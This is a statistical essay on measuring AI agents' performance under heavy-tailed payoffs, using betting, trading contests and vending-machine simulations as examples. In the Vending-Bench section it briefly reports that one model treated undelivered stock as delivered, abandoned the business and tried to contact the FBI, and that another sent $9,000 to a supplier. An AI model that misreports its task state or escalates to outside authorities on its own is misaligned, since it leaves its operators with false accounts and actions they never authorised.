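The mean return is the right number for an owner who gives the agent a fresh $10,000 each session, as the test did. With GPT-OSS-120B, that owner would have ended the year $1,439 ahead, even though the median session lost 3.2%. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that "mean return is the wrong summary statistic here". But the data give only an imprecise estimate of the mean, with a 95% interval from −1.20% to +1.58% a session. The simulated trades also cost almost nothing to execute, and realistic costs would turn the $1,439 profit into a loss of about $1,600.

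### Growth when the agent reinvests

The mean is the wrong number for an agent that repeatedly risks its whole balance. Suppose each round multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The mean multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But one good round and one bad round multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds. The typical multiplier per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so the agent's wealth typically shrinks by about 5.1% a round.

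The gap widens over time. After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all possible paths is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131 times the starting amount. The median path has 50 good and 50 bad rounds and ends with 0.5% of the starting amount. An agent needs at least 56 good rounds to end with more than it started with, and the chance of that is about 14%. More than half of the average comes from paths with at least 71 good rounds, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts.

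For reinvested capital, the useful summary is the growth rate, which is the average logarithm of each round's multiplier. Here it is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053 a round. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so over many independent rounds the average logarithm settles near its expected value, which determines long-run growth on almost every path. When returns are small, the growth rate is close to the mean return minus half the variance, so higher volatility lowers growth even when the mean stays the same.

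GPT-OSS-120B probably illustrates this. The width of its interval implies that its session returns had a standard deviation of about 7%. Subtracting half the variance, about 0.26%, from the average gain of 0.14% gives a growth rate of around −0.12% a session. If the model had carried its balance forward and kept its stakes in proportion to it, the account would have shrunk by around a tenth over the year, even though the separate $10,000 accounts made a small profit.

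The stake matters as much as the odds. In the example with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.6, an agent that risks a quarter of its wealth each round multiplies its total wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and grows by 0.6% a round on a typical path. This fraction, called the Kelly stake, gives the fastest typical growth of any fixed fraction for this bet. If the agent risks more than half its wealth each round, its wealth typically shrinks.

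The long-shot record changes just as sharply. With seven wins in 200 bets, an agent's bankroll would grow by 134% if it staked 1% of the bankroll each time, and shrink by 71% if it staked 5%. The bets and results are identical, and the order of the wins doesn't matter when the fraction staked is fixed. A growth rate therefore measures both how well an agent chooses bets and how well it decides how much to risk on them. To separate the two, an evaluator can recalculate the record with equal stakes. If the agent does well with equal stakes but poorly with its own, its owner may be able to fix the problem by limiting how much it can bet.

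The growth rate also has weaknesses. A single total loss makes it minus infinity, whatever the earlier results were. It is also a poor measure for an owner who withdraws the winnings after each round and stakes the same amount again, because that owner's results add up instead of multiplying. If an owner splits the money among many agents with independent results and evens out their balances after every round, the growth rate of the total moves back towards the mean of 5%. If the owner doesn't even out the balances, nearly all the accounts shrink and the total depends on a very few lucky ones.

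### When only the best attempt counts

For some tasks, failures do little harm and one success is enough. A mathematician with a reliable way to check proofs can discard 99 bad ones and keep the good one. The natural summary for such tasks is the best of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

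So we can learn little from the best result without knowing the number of attempts. The long-shot agent's best bet paid 50 units, but a no-skill player has a 98% chance of at least one such win in 200 bets. The same problem applies to whole runs. About 11% of no-skill runs reach seven wins, so if someone makes ten such runs and publishes only the best, it has a 68% chance of matching or beating the long-shot agent's +75%. A bettor also loses money on every failure, unlike the mathematician.

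Agarwal and colleagues found that this had distorted a published comparison. Some researchers reported an agent's maximum score during training or across runs, while others reported its score at the end. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat DER, but CURL's developers had used a scoring method based on maximums. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those reported for CURL.

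OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows why the number of attempts should be reported along with the number of successes. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was therefore roughly 9%, which is remarkable for research problems. The same 372 results would be just as valuable to mathematics if the model had tried 400,000 problems to get them, but a mathematician with one problem to solve would have much less reason to use the model.

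The 9% includes partial progress, so the rate of full solutions is lower, and it applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. It also doesn't show what repeated attempts would achieve. If every problem had an independent 9% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would solve or advance about 60% of them. Ten attempts would add nothing if the model could only ever handle the same 9% of problems and always did so. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to run the agent several times on each problem and report how many attempts each success took, as well as how many were made on problems where none succeeded.

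## Putting an interval around the average

The long-shot agent's average gross payoff is 1.75 units per unit staked, and an agent that breaks even averages 1. To see whether chance could explain the gap, we need a confidence interval around the average. When a few wins make up most of the return, different ways of computing the interval can give noticeably different results, and some fail outright.

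### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap described in the first section is called the percentile bootstrap. We sort the 10,000 resampled averages and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250, which leaves the middle 95%.

For the long-shot agent, each draw has a 3.5% chance of picking a win, and each win adds 0.25 to the resample's average. The middle 95% of resamples have between 2 and 12 wins, so the interval runs from 0.50 to 3.00. A fresh set of 10,000 resamples may put the upper end at 3.25, because the cutoff falls very close to the boundary between 12 and 13 wins. More resamples make the ends steadier, and Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 for their summary scores.

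With few runs, the simple percentile version did better than three others, including one that corrects for bias and skewness and that statisticians usually consider more accurate. Its intervals had the most accurate coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) while staying narrow.

### Resampling within tasks

Suppose an agent plays 26 games five times each. The stratified bootstrap resamples each game separately, drawing five scores with replacement from that game's five, and then computes the summary, such as the IQM, over all 130 drawn scores. Every resample therefore has five runs of each game, as the real experiment does. If we instead pooled all 130 scores and drew from the pool, some resamples would contain twelve runs of one game and none of another.

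Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by running one algorithm 200 times on the 26 Atari games and treating the result as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of these runs and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained that value. The intervals for the median and the IQM were accurate with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three.

Most of the problem arises because resampling three runs understates the variance within each game by a third on average. This makes an interval for the mean score about 18% too narrow, so an interval labelled 95% covers the true mean roughly 89% of the time. An evaluator would have to request a 98% interval to get 95% coverage. With ten runs, the interval is only about 5% too narrow.

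Pooling the games helps a lot. For the mean score on a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games its coverage was still below 95% with 30. Scores on one game are often lopsided or heavy-tailed, and there are no other games to average this out. An evaluator whose agent works in only one market has the same problem.

Computing an interval for the difference between two agents is a better way to compare them than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. On the Atari games, the interval for the difference between the algorithms SPR and DER included zero with 5 to 15 runs. More runs showed that SPR was better, so reporting "no improvement" after 15 runs would have been a mistake.

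### Episodes that share an event

The bootstrap treats every draw as independent. Bets on the same football match aren't independent, because one surprising result can make several of them win together. We therefore resample whole clusters of bets, drawing matches at random with replacement and keeping all the bets on each match we draw.

Suppose the long-shot agent's 200 bets covered only 50 matches, with four bets on each, and its seven wins came from three matches, with three, two and two wins. The average is the same, but the wins now come from three independent events instead of seven, so the interval is wider. It runs from 0 to 4.00 when we resample matches, compared with 0.50 to 3.00 when we resample single bets. The lower end falls to zero because about 4.5% of the resamples contain none of the three winning matches.

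Each cluster should be the largest group of episodes whose results depend on the same chance events. For bets, that is often all the bets on one match. For trades, it is often all the trades from one day or one market event. If there are only a handful of clusters, the few-runs problem returns, however many episodes each cluster contains.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly resampled whole games as well as runs. The intervals became much wider because they now described how an agent would do on a different set of games, rather than on the same games again, as when only the runs are resampled.

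### Three intervals for the long-shot agent

If the agent's bets are independent, we can compare the bootstrap with two older methods. One is the normal approximation, which takes the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The agent's payoffs have a standard deviation of 9.19 units, so the standard error is 9.19/√200, or 0.65, and the interval is 1.75 ± 1.27.

The exact binomial method relies on every win paying the same. Its lower limit for the win rate is 1.42%, at which seven or more wins would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is 7.08%, at which seven or fewer would have the same chance. Multiplying both limits by 50 converts them to average payoffs.

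| Method | 95% interval for the average gross payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0.48 to 3.02 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.50 to 3.00 |
| Exact binomial | 0.71 to 3.54 |

All three intervals include 1, so none rules out that the agent has no skill. They also include 1.5, the average of a skilled agent that wins 3% of its bets.

The exact interval sits higher than the other two. A record with few wins has a low average and a small estimated spread, so the normal and bootstrap intervals are narrowest when the agent has been unlucky. After one win in 200 bets, the normal interval ends at 0.74 and the bootstrap interval at 0.75, so both would rule out the no-skill average of 1. But a player with no skill has a 9% chance of winning at most once. The exact interval extends to 1.38, so it includes 1.

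At the other end, the exact interval excludes break-even from nine wins upwards, while the other two need eleven. It is better at both ends here and takes no extra work, so there is little reason to use another method for independent bets that all pay the same.

### Records that miss the big win

The bootstrap cannot produce payoffs missing from the record, which matters most when wins are very rare. Suppose an agent wins once in 500 episodes on average, and each win pays 600 units on a stake of 1. Its true average is 1.2 units per episode, a healthy profit. But the chance of no wins in 200 episodes is (1 − 1/500)^200, or 67%.

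When a record contains no wins, every resample consists of zeros and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. This suggests perfect certainty, but the interval misses the true average of 1.2. Most records with at least one win produce an interval that contains 1.2, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true average only about 33% of the time. For zero wins in 200 attempts, the exact binomial interval extends from 0 to about 11 units, which correctly shows the owner that the record is inconclusive.

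Longer records don't always remove the problem. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that for any number of episodes, some win rate is so low that most records contain no win. The bootstrap therefore has no guaranteed minimum coverage, even when payoffs are capped. With 2,000 episodes, a win rate of one in 5,000 causes the same failure.

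### When the variance is infinite

Heavy tails break the bootstrap in a second way, even if the record contains plenty of large wins. A payoff distribution can have a finite mean but an infinite variance, like the one AngelList fitted to early-stage investments, which has a tail index of 1.3. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the average then stays random however much data we collect. Two evaluators with enormous records of the same agent would get bootstrap distributions of different shapes, and neither would converge to the correct one.

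Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, traced this to a few extreme values that determine the whole result. For example, the venture investor from the first section had 200 stakes that paid back 160 units in total and one that paid 1,000, for an average of 5.8. A resample leaves out the giant payoff 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, and includes it twice or more the remaining 26%. The bootstrap averages therefore cluster near 0.8, 5.8, 10.7 and 15.7. Where these clusters fall depends almost entirely on the size of one payoff, and another investor with the same long-run prospects would have a different largest payoff.

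The problem starts almost exactly where the variance becomes infinite. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild form of the bootstrap needs finite variance to work reliably as the sample grows.

One repair is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, in which each resample contains m payoffs, far fewer than the n in the record, instead of all n. With m = 400 and n = 10,000, only about 4% of resamples include the largest payoff. The rest lack it, just as most real records lack the even larger payoffs that the agent could have had.

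These small resamples show how far an average of m = 400 payoffs strays from the average of all n = 10,000. To get the interval, we shrink those errors to the size appropriate for 10,000 payoffs. If the payoffs have finite variance, we multiply by √(m/n), or 0.2. If they have a tail index α between 1 and 2, we multiply by (m/n)^(1 − 1/α), which is 0.48 when α is 1.3. In that case, an evaluator who used the square root would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

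The repair requires the tail index, which is hard to estimate, and a value for m. Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, note that the papers that proved the method valid gave no practical advice on choosing m. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, also note that remedies based on small subsamples produce much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap.

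Romano and Wolf's method doesn't require an estimate of the tail index. It draws subsamples without replacement and divides the error of each subsample's average by that subsample's standard error. A giant payoff enlarges both numbers, so the ratio stays moderate even when the variance is infinite. The middle 95% of these ratios then replaces the usual range of −1.96 to 1.96. The evaluator still has to choose the subsample size. If the subsamples are almost as large as the full record, their averages are nearly the same, and the interval shrinks towards a single point.

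All these guarantees apply to very long records, and heavy tails make the average converge slowly. Halving its error takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about 20 times as much when the tail index is 1.3. I would not trust any of these repairs on 200 episodes from such a distribution.

### Why the payoffs need a limit

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can work for every payoff distribution. If we know only that the payoffs have a finite mean, any method that always returns an interval with two finite ends has a guaranteed coverage of zero, so for any required coverage above zero, there is a payoff distribution on which the method falls short. This is still true if we also assume that the variance is finite.

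For any agent, we can imagine a second that is identical except for a 1-in-20,000 chance per episode of a payoff of a million units. That chance adds 50 units to the second agent's average, but 99% of its 200-episode records contain no such payoff and look exactly like the first agent's. An interval narrow enough to be useful for the first agent will therefore almost always miss the second agent's average. With a rarer and larger payoff, the same problem arises for any other method or any longer record.

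To tell whether an agent makes money, we need only a lower limit on its average payoff. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the case of payoffs that can't fall below zero, where an upper limit is impossible. A lower limit is still available. We choose a cap before seeing the data, count every larger payoff as equal to the cap, and compute a lower limit for the average of the capped payoffs. The true average can't be smaller than the capped average, so the limit is valid for it too.

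Capping each payoff at 50 units reduces the venture investor's 1,160 units to at most 210 on 201 stakes, an average of 1.04. Any sensible lower limit for that average is below 1, because a single payoff of 1,000 units is very little evidence of how often others will follow.

An agent that sells options or insurance has the opposite problem. Its gains are limited but its losses may not be, so no record of steady profits can guarantee a lower limit on its average return unless the evaluator also knows the largest possible loss.

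### What a known cap makes possible

Guaranteed intervals exist when the payoffs have known limits. Romano and Wolf (2000) showed that in very long records these can be as narrow as intervals from the normal approximation. In short records they are often much wider, and the choice of method makes a large difference.

The oldest standard method uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent payoffs between 0 and B, the interval is the average plus or minus

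B × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. For the long-shot agent, B is 50 and n is 200, so the margin is 4.80 units and the interval runs from 0 to 6.55. It is wide because the formula allows for the worst case, in which half the payoffs are 0 and half are 50. The agent's payoffs vary much less than that.

Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data. One standard version has the margin

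s × √(2 ln(4/δ) / n) + 7B ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The first term adapts to the agent, and the second pays for the risk that the record has missed some of the variance. After 200 long-shot bets the terms are 1.93 and 2.57, so the interval still runs from 0 to 6.25. After 2,000 bets with the same win rate, the margin would be 0.86, compared with 1.52 for Hoeffding. The second term shrinks in proportion to the number of bets, which is why the method improves so much on long records.

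*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a considerably better method. To test whether the true average could be m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each payoff before it arrives, at odds that would be fair if the average were m. No strategy can make money on average if m is correct, so if the gambler gets rich, m is probably wrong. We play one such game for every possible m, and the interval contains every m for which the gambler has not reached 1/δ units, or 20 units for a 95% interval.

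To test the break-even value of 1 for the long-shot agent, the gambler copies the agent's bets at their fair price, staking 1% of the gambler's wealth on each. A win multiplies that wealth by 1.49 and a loss multiplies it by 0.99. After seven wins and 193 losses, the gambler has 1.49^7 × 0.99^193 = 2.34 units, far below 20, so break-even stays in the interval. That figure is almost the same as the factor of 2.4 by which the record favoured skill in the first section, because the wealth in such a game is a likelihood ratio, a comparison of how well two explanations predict the data.

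The full method splits the starting money between a gambler who bets that the average is above m and another who bets that it is below. If we fix the size of the bets in advance to suit a win rate of about 3%, and cap the second gambler's loss on any bet at half their wealth, the interval for the long-shot record is 0.36 to 4.15. It is wider than the exact binomial interval but much narrower than the other two guaranteed ones, and it also works when the wins have different sizes. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the largest improvements for payoffs that, like those of long shots, are lopsided and have a low variance relative to their range.

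### Checking the record after every bet

Owners rarely wait for a planned number of bets before looking at the results. They watch the balance and act when it looks convincing. This makes an ordinary interval wrong more often than its stated 5%, because that error rate applies to a single look.

The exact binomial method has only a 2% chance of placing a no-skill player's interval entirely above break-even if we check once, after 200 long-shot bets. If we check after every bet and stop the first time this happens, the chance rises to about 10%. The risk is especially high in the first few bets. If the first bet wins, the interval already starts at 1.25, which is above break-even.

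The betting method solves this without any correction. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. The intervals after each bet therefore form a confidence sequence: there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. An owner can check the interval after every bet, stop early when the agent seems good, or extend an inconclusive test.

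The gambler may change the size of the bets, as long as each bet depends only on earlier payoffs. The payoffs don't have to be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume only that the expected payoff of each episode, given everything before it, stays the same. An agent can switch from safe choices to risky ones after a loss without invalidating the interval, provided that its expected payoff doesn't change. If the agent is learning or its market is getting worse, the expected payoff does change, so there is no single average to put an interval around.

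### The median of means

For uncapped payoffs with a finite variance, statisticians often recommend the median of means. We split the record into k blocks of equal size, average each block, and take the median of the block averages. One giant payoff can spoil only one block. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give its error bound. With blocks of m episodes and a true standard deviation σ, the chance that the estimate misses the true average by more than 2σ/√m is at most e^(−k/8). With n episodes and about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, the error is at most

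σ × √(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

If we know only that the variance is finite, the general guarantee for the ordinary average is σ/√(nδ), which grows very quickly as we demand more certainty. At 99.9% confidence, this bound is about twice as large as the one for the median of means, but at 95% it is less than half as large. The median of means has the better guarantee only above roughly 99.4%. To turn either bound into an interval, we need to know σ or an upper limit on it, and σ is difficult to estimate when the tail is heavy.

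The long-shot agent shows how badly this method suits rare wins. With 8 blocks of 25 bets, one win adds 2 units to its block's average, so the block averages can only be 0, 2, 4 and so on. The final estimate depends on how the seven wins happen to fall among the blocks:

| Blocks with at least one win | Median of means | Chance, if the seven wins fall at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 2 | 69% |
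| 4 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 4% |

The same seven wins can make the agent appear to double its money, break even or lose everything, depending only on their order. The bound doesn't help either, because it allows an error of more than 2.8 units with a probability of up to 37%, even with the no-skill player's standard deviation of 7. A 95% guarantee requires 24 blocks, but seven wins can fall in at most seven of them, so the median would always be zero. The method would then remove all the evidence of skill, as the IQM of single bets did in the previous section.

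Using a different estimator doesn't remove the difficulty. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, for payoffs with a given variance, no estimator can have a fundamentally smaller error in every case. Their proof uses two imaginary agents that usually get nothing, but one occasionally wins a large amount and the other occasionally loses the same amount. Until a large win or loss occurs, the two agents have identical records, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

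The median of means works better when each block contains many wins, as it might in a record of tens of thousands of trades with an occasional extreme result. Even then, its estimate tends to fall below the true average if the large payoffs are all gains.

### Which interval to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the payoffs have a cap and whether the wins differ in size.

| Payoffs | Interval | Main condition |
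| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bets with one size of win | Exact binomial | One check, after a planned number of bets |
| Wins of different sizes below a known cap | Betting-based interval | The cap is a real maximum |
| Capped payoffs that the owner watches continuously | Betting-based confidence sequence | The expected payoff doesn't change |
| Many wins, none of which dominates | Percentile bootstrap | Resample whole clusters if episodes share events |
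| Scores on several tasks | Stratified bootstrap | About ten runs per task |
| No known cap, but never below zero | Lower limit only, from payoffs reduced to a cap | Choose the cap before seeing the data |
| No cap, tail index between 1 and 2 | Subsampling with each subsample's own standard error | Thousands of episodes at least |
| Tail index of 1 or less | None | The average is infinite |

An agent may belong in a different row if its bets share events. If several long-shot bets depend on the same match, the exact binomial interval is too narrow, even though every win pays 50 units. We can instead treat each match as one episode and add up the payoffs from its bets. The four bets on a match can pay at most 200 units in total, so a betting-based interval over the 50 matches is still valid.

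## How many episodes and runs are needed, and what to repeat

The long-shot agent's 200 bets are too few to tell a skilled agent from a no-skill player. An evaluator can calculate how many bets are needed before running the test.

### The sample size for long shots

The calculation needs four numbers. The no-skill win rate p₀ is 2% and the skilled rate p₁ is 3%. The evaluator also decides how many no-skill players may pass by mistake, here 5%, and how many skilled agents should pass, here 80%. This last figure is the test's power. A bell-curve approximation then gives the number of bets:

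n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean 5% of the time and more than 0.842 above it 20% of the time. The numerator is then 0.140 and the denominator 0.0001, so the test takes about 1,400 bets, seven times as many as we have on record. Because wins come in whole numbers, the exact figure is slightly higher, at about 1,500 bets with a pass mark of 40 wins. Over that many bets, a no-skill player would average 30 wins and a skilled agent 45.

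An agent needs at least eight wins in 200 bets to pass a test with a 5% error rate, so the long-shot agent fails with seven. But three out of four agents with a true win rate of 3% would also fail.

The size of the advantage matters more than anything else in the formula.

| Bet | Skilled win rate | Skilled net return | Bets needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 50 | 2.5% | +25% | 5,200 |
| Pays 50 | 3% | +50% | 1,400 |
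| Pays 50 | 4% | +100% | 390 |
| Pays 2 | 75% | +50% | 23 |

Evaluators should enter the smallest advantage that would make the agent worth using. Entering the observed win rate instead makes the plan too short if the record was lucky. The long-shot agent's observed 3.5% would give about 660 bets, less than half the number needed if its true rate is 3%.

At one bet a day, 1,400 bets take almost four years, and the model behind the agent will probably be obsolete by then. A feasible test needs many bets a day or a bigger advantage.

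### When the tail is heavy

The formula above relies on the square-root rule, which needs a finite variance. If payoffs have a tail index α between 1 and 2, the largest of n payoffs typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). That payoff dominates the error of the sum, so after dividing by n, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1).

When α is 1.5, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of n. Halving it takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times under the square-root rule, and reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many, compared with 100. An investor with 200 stakes who wants to cut the error to a quarter needs 12,800 stakes instead of 3,200.

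A pilot study doesn't help much in choosing the number of episodes. Evaluators normally run a few episodes, measure the standard deviation and put it into a sample-size formula. With a tail index of 1.5, the true standard deviation is infinite, and the measured one typically grows by about 40% for every eightfold increase in the number of episodes. A sample size calculated from the pilot is therefore too small. Simulating returns from distributions with several plausible tails, with a realistic cap on the largest payoff, gives a more reliable range of sample sizes.

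### More seeds on the same history

Suppose an evaluator replays last year's football season to the long-shot agent 100 times, with a different seed each time. If the agent picks the same 200 bets every time, it wins the same seven. The evaluator then has 20,000 bets and a return of +75% in every run, but no more evidence of skill than the first run gave.

Two sources of randomness contribute to a run's return. One is the agent's own, which changes with the seed. The other comes from the world, such as match results or market prices. Call their standard deviations σ_A and σ_W. With W independent histories and S seeds on each, the variance of the average return is

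σ_W² / W + σ_A² / (W × S).

More seeds reduce only the second term. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variance the same way for tests with many tasks, where repeating each task reduces only the variance within tasks.

Suppose a trading agent has a σ_W of 10 percentage points and a σ_A of 5, close to the value implied by the 5.2-point average gap between Wang's seeds.

| Histories | Seeds on each | Standard error of the average return |
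| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 11.2 points |
| 1 | 5 | 10.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 1 | 2.5 points |

If we calculated the standard error only from the differences between 100 seeds, we would get 0.5 points, when the real standard error is 10 points. An interval based on the smaller figure would be correct only for how the agent would do if last year's events happened again.

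Sometimes the agent's own randomness accounts for most of the variance. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, ran four configurations five times on each of 213 scenarios. On all nine metrics, the variance between trials of the same scenario exceeded the variance between scenarios. Repeating a scenario is informative in such cases, but a new scenario is still better if it takes no more resources than a repeat, because it reduces both terms in the formula.

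A new history usually costs more than another run on an existing one. If preparing a history costs c_W and each run on it costs c_A, the most economical number of seeds per history is (σ_A/σ_W) × √(c_W/c_A). With the standard deviations above and a history that costs 20 times as much as a run, this is about two. Estimating σ_A and σ_W separately also requires at least two seeds on some histories.

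A related formula shows how many runs a ranking needs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the configurations under test. The average of n runs then has a reliability of

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance between agents' averages reflects real differences between the agents. Reaching it takes four runs per agent if the ICC is 0.5 and 36 if the ICC is 0.1. In a group where half the agents win 3% of their long shots and half win 2%, a run of 200 bets has an ICC of about 0.17. A ranking with a reliability of 0.8 then takes 20 runs, or about 4,000 bets per agent, all of which have to be new.

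### A live market happens only once

This is difficult with trading agents because replaying past markets is unreliable. As ThinkAdvisor points out in a Bloomberg story on AI trading contests, a model tested on an old market may have been trained on data that includes the prices that followed. Live markets avoid that problem but provide only one price history at a time, so 100 copies of an agent run side by side will all trade through the same prices.

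Alpha Arena is the best-known live contest. In its first season, in October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies for 17 days. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen3-Max finished with a gain of $2,232 and DeepSeek v3.1 with a gain of $489. GPT-5 lost the most, $6,267, and the other three models lost between $3,081 and $5,671.

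The models received new data every two to three minutes, so they made thousands of decisions, but the number of independent episodes was far smaller. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one bitcoin trade that Claude Sonnet 4.5 held through 443 consecutive evaluations. Just before the trade closed, Claude's account was up $2,296 (23%), and $1,756 of that gain came from this one position. Two weeks later the account was down 31%.

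Nof1 did not expect any model to do well, and it wrote before the season ended that "early successes may be the result of luck". Rankings had changed between its trial runs. The models' habits were steadier. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, for instance, and Qwen took the largest positions. A habit shows up in hundreds of decisions, so a short contest can measure it much better than it can measure profit. The habits also make profit harder to interpret, because a model that nearly always bets on rising prices is making one large bet on the market's direction, however many trades it makes.

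The six final returns had a standard deviation of about 35 points, which reflects both chance and differences between the models. If one model's returns varied that much from season to season, detecting a true advantage of 10 points a season, with the error rates used for the long shots, would take about 76 seasons, or three and a half years of contests held back to back.

In the later season, called 1.5, eight models traded American technology stocks for two weeks in four separate contests, again with $10,000 per account. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. If every account had had an independent 50% chance of a profit, six or fewer would have been profitable in about one season in 3,700. But the accounts weren't independent, because they shared the same two weeks of prices and each model appeared four times, so the result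 is much weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

Grok 4.20 got the best result, in the contest that let models see their rivals' performance. According to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on both seasons, it made 34.6% there and 12.1% across all four contests, so its other three accounts averaged under 5%. Seeing the rivals may have helped, or that account may have been the lucky one of the four, and a single season isn't enough to tell which.

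Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, blamed the losses on poor timing, badly sized positions and too much trading. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that most such contests are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. All 11 contests he tracked had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. These combined results are more useful than any single contest's winner because they cover several markets and periods. Nof1 plans to run longer seasons and include simple strategies, such as buy-and-hold, as controls.

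Running a contest for longer adds new market history, but slowly. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues ranked agents built on ten model families after six weeks of live currency trading. Qwen, Kimi and Seed were ahead, and the test is continuing. Adding more markets over the same period also helps, but less than their number suggests. Six coins with pairwise correlations of 0.7 provide about as much independent evidence as 1.3 uncorrelated coins.

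### Five runs of a vending machine

A simulated business can be restarted, and researchers usually average five runs. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine, which meant stocking it, setting prices and paying its costs. Daily sales vary randomly, so chance affects both the simulated world and the agent's behavior anew in each run.

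Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it treated deliveries as complete before they arrived, failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Its net worth grew in three of the five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini, which averaged $907.

These figures give a lower limit on the spread. Two of Sonnet's runs ended with no more than the initial $500, so the other three must have averaged at least $3,370. The standard deviation between runs was therefore at least $1,580, and a standard 95% interval for the average extends at least $1,960 in each direction. Sonnet's lead of $1,311 over o3-mini could plausibly be due to chance. Backlund and Petersson also compared the models with a human, who made $844, but that result comes from one person playing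 once.

Five runs give a poor estimate of the spread itself. Even if the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from those runs.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year, and Epoch AI reports that its headline score is again an average of five runs. Published scores often leave out the spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives Vending-Bench scores of $5,680 for Fable 5 at its best effort level (a setting for how much the model reasons) and $5,787 for Claude Opus 4.8. It gives no range for either score, although it gives one for a legal benchmark that was also run five times. If both scores are averages of five runs, the $107 gap would be convincing only if each model's runs had a standard deviation below about $75. If the standard deviation were $1,000, detecting a true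 gap of $107 would take over 1,000 runs of each model.

One bad decision can shift the average by much more than $107. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 sent over $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership". Losing that much in one run lowers a five-run average by more than $1,800. Differences between models can also be large. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

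Cost is the obvious reason for stopping at five runs. Each run of the original benchmark took five to ten hours, and its makers said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that re-running the leading models is very expensive.

### Getting more precision from each run

When the aim is to compare two agents, giving both the same episodes removes much of the shared luck. If the two agents' payoffs have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the average difference over n episodes has a variance of

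2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

If two agents' returns on the same episodes have a correlation of 0.8, a paired test needs a fifth as many episodes as an unpaired one. If two long-shot bettors choose the same bet on three matches out of four, pairing cuts the variance of the difference between their returns to about a quarter, because the identical bets cancel out.

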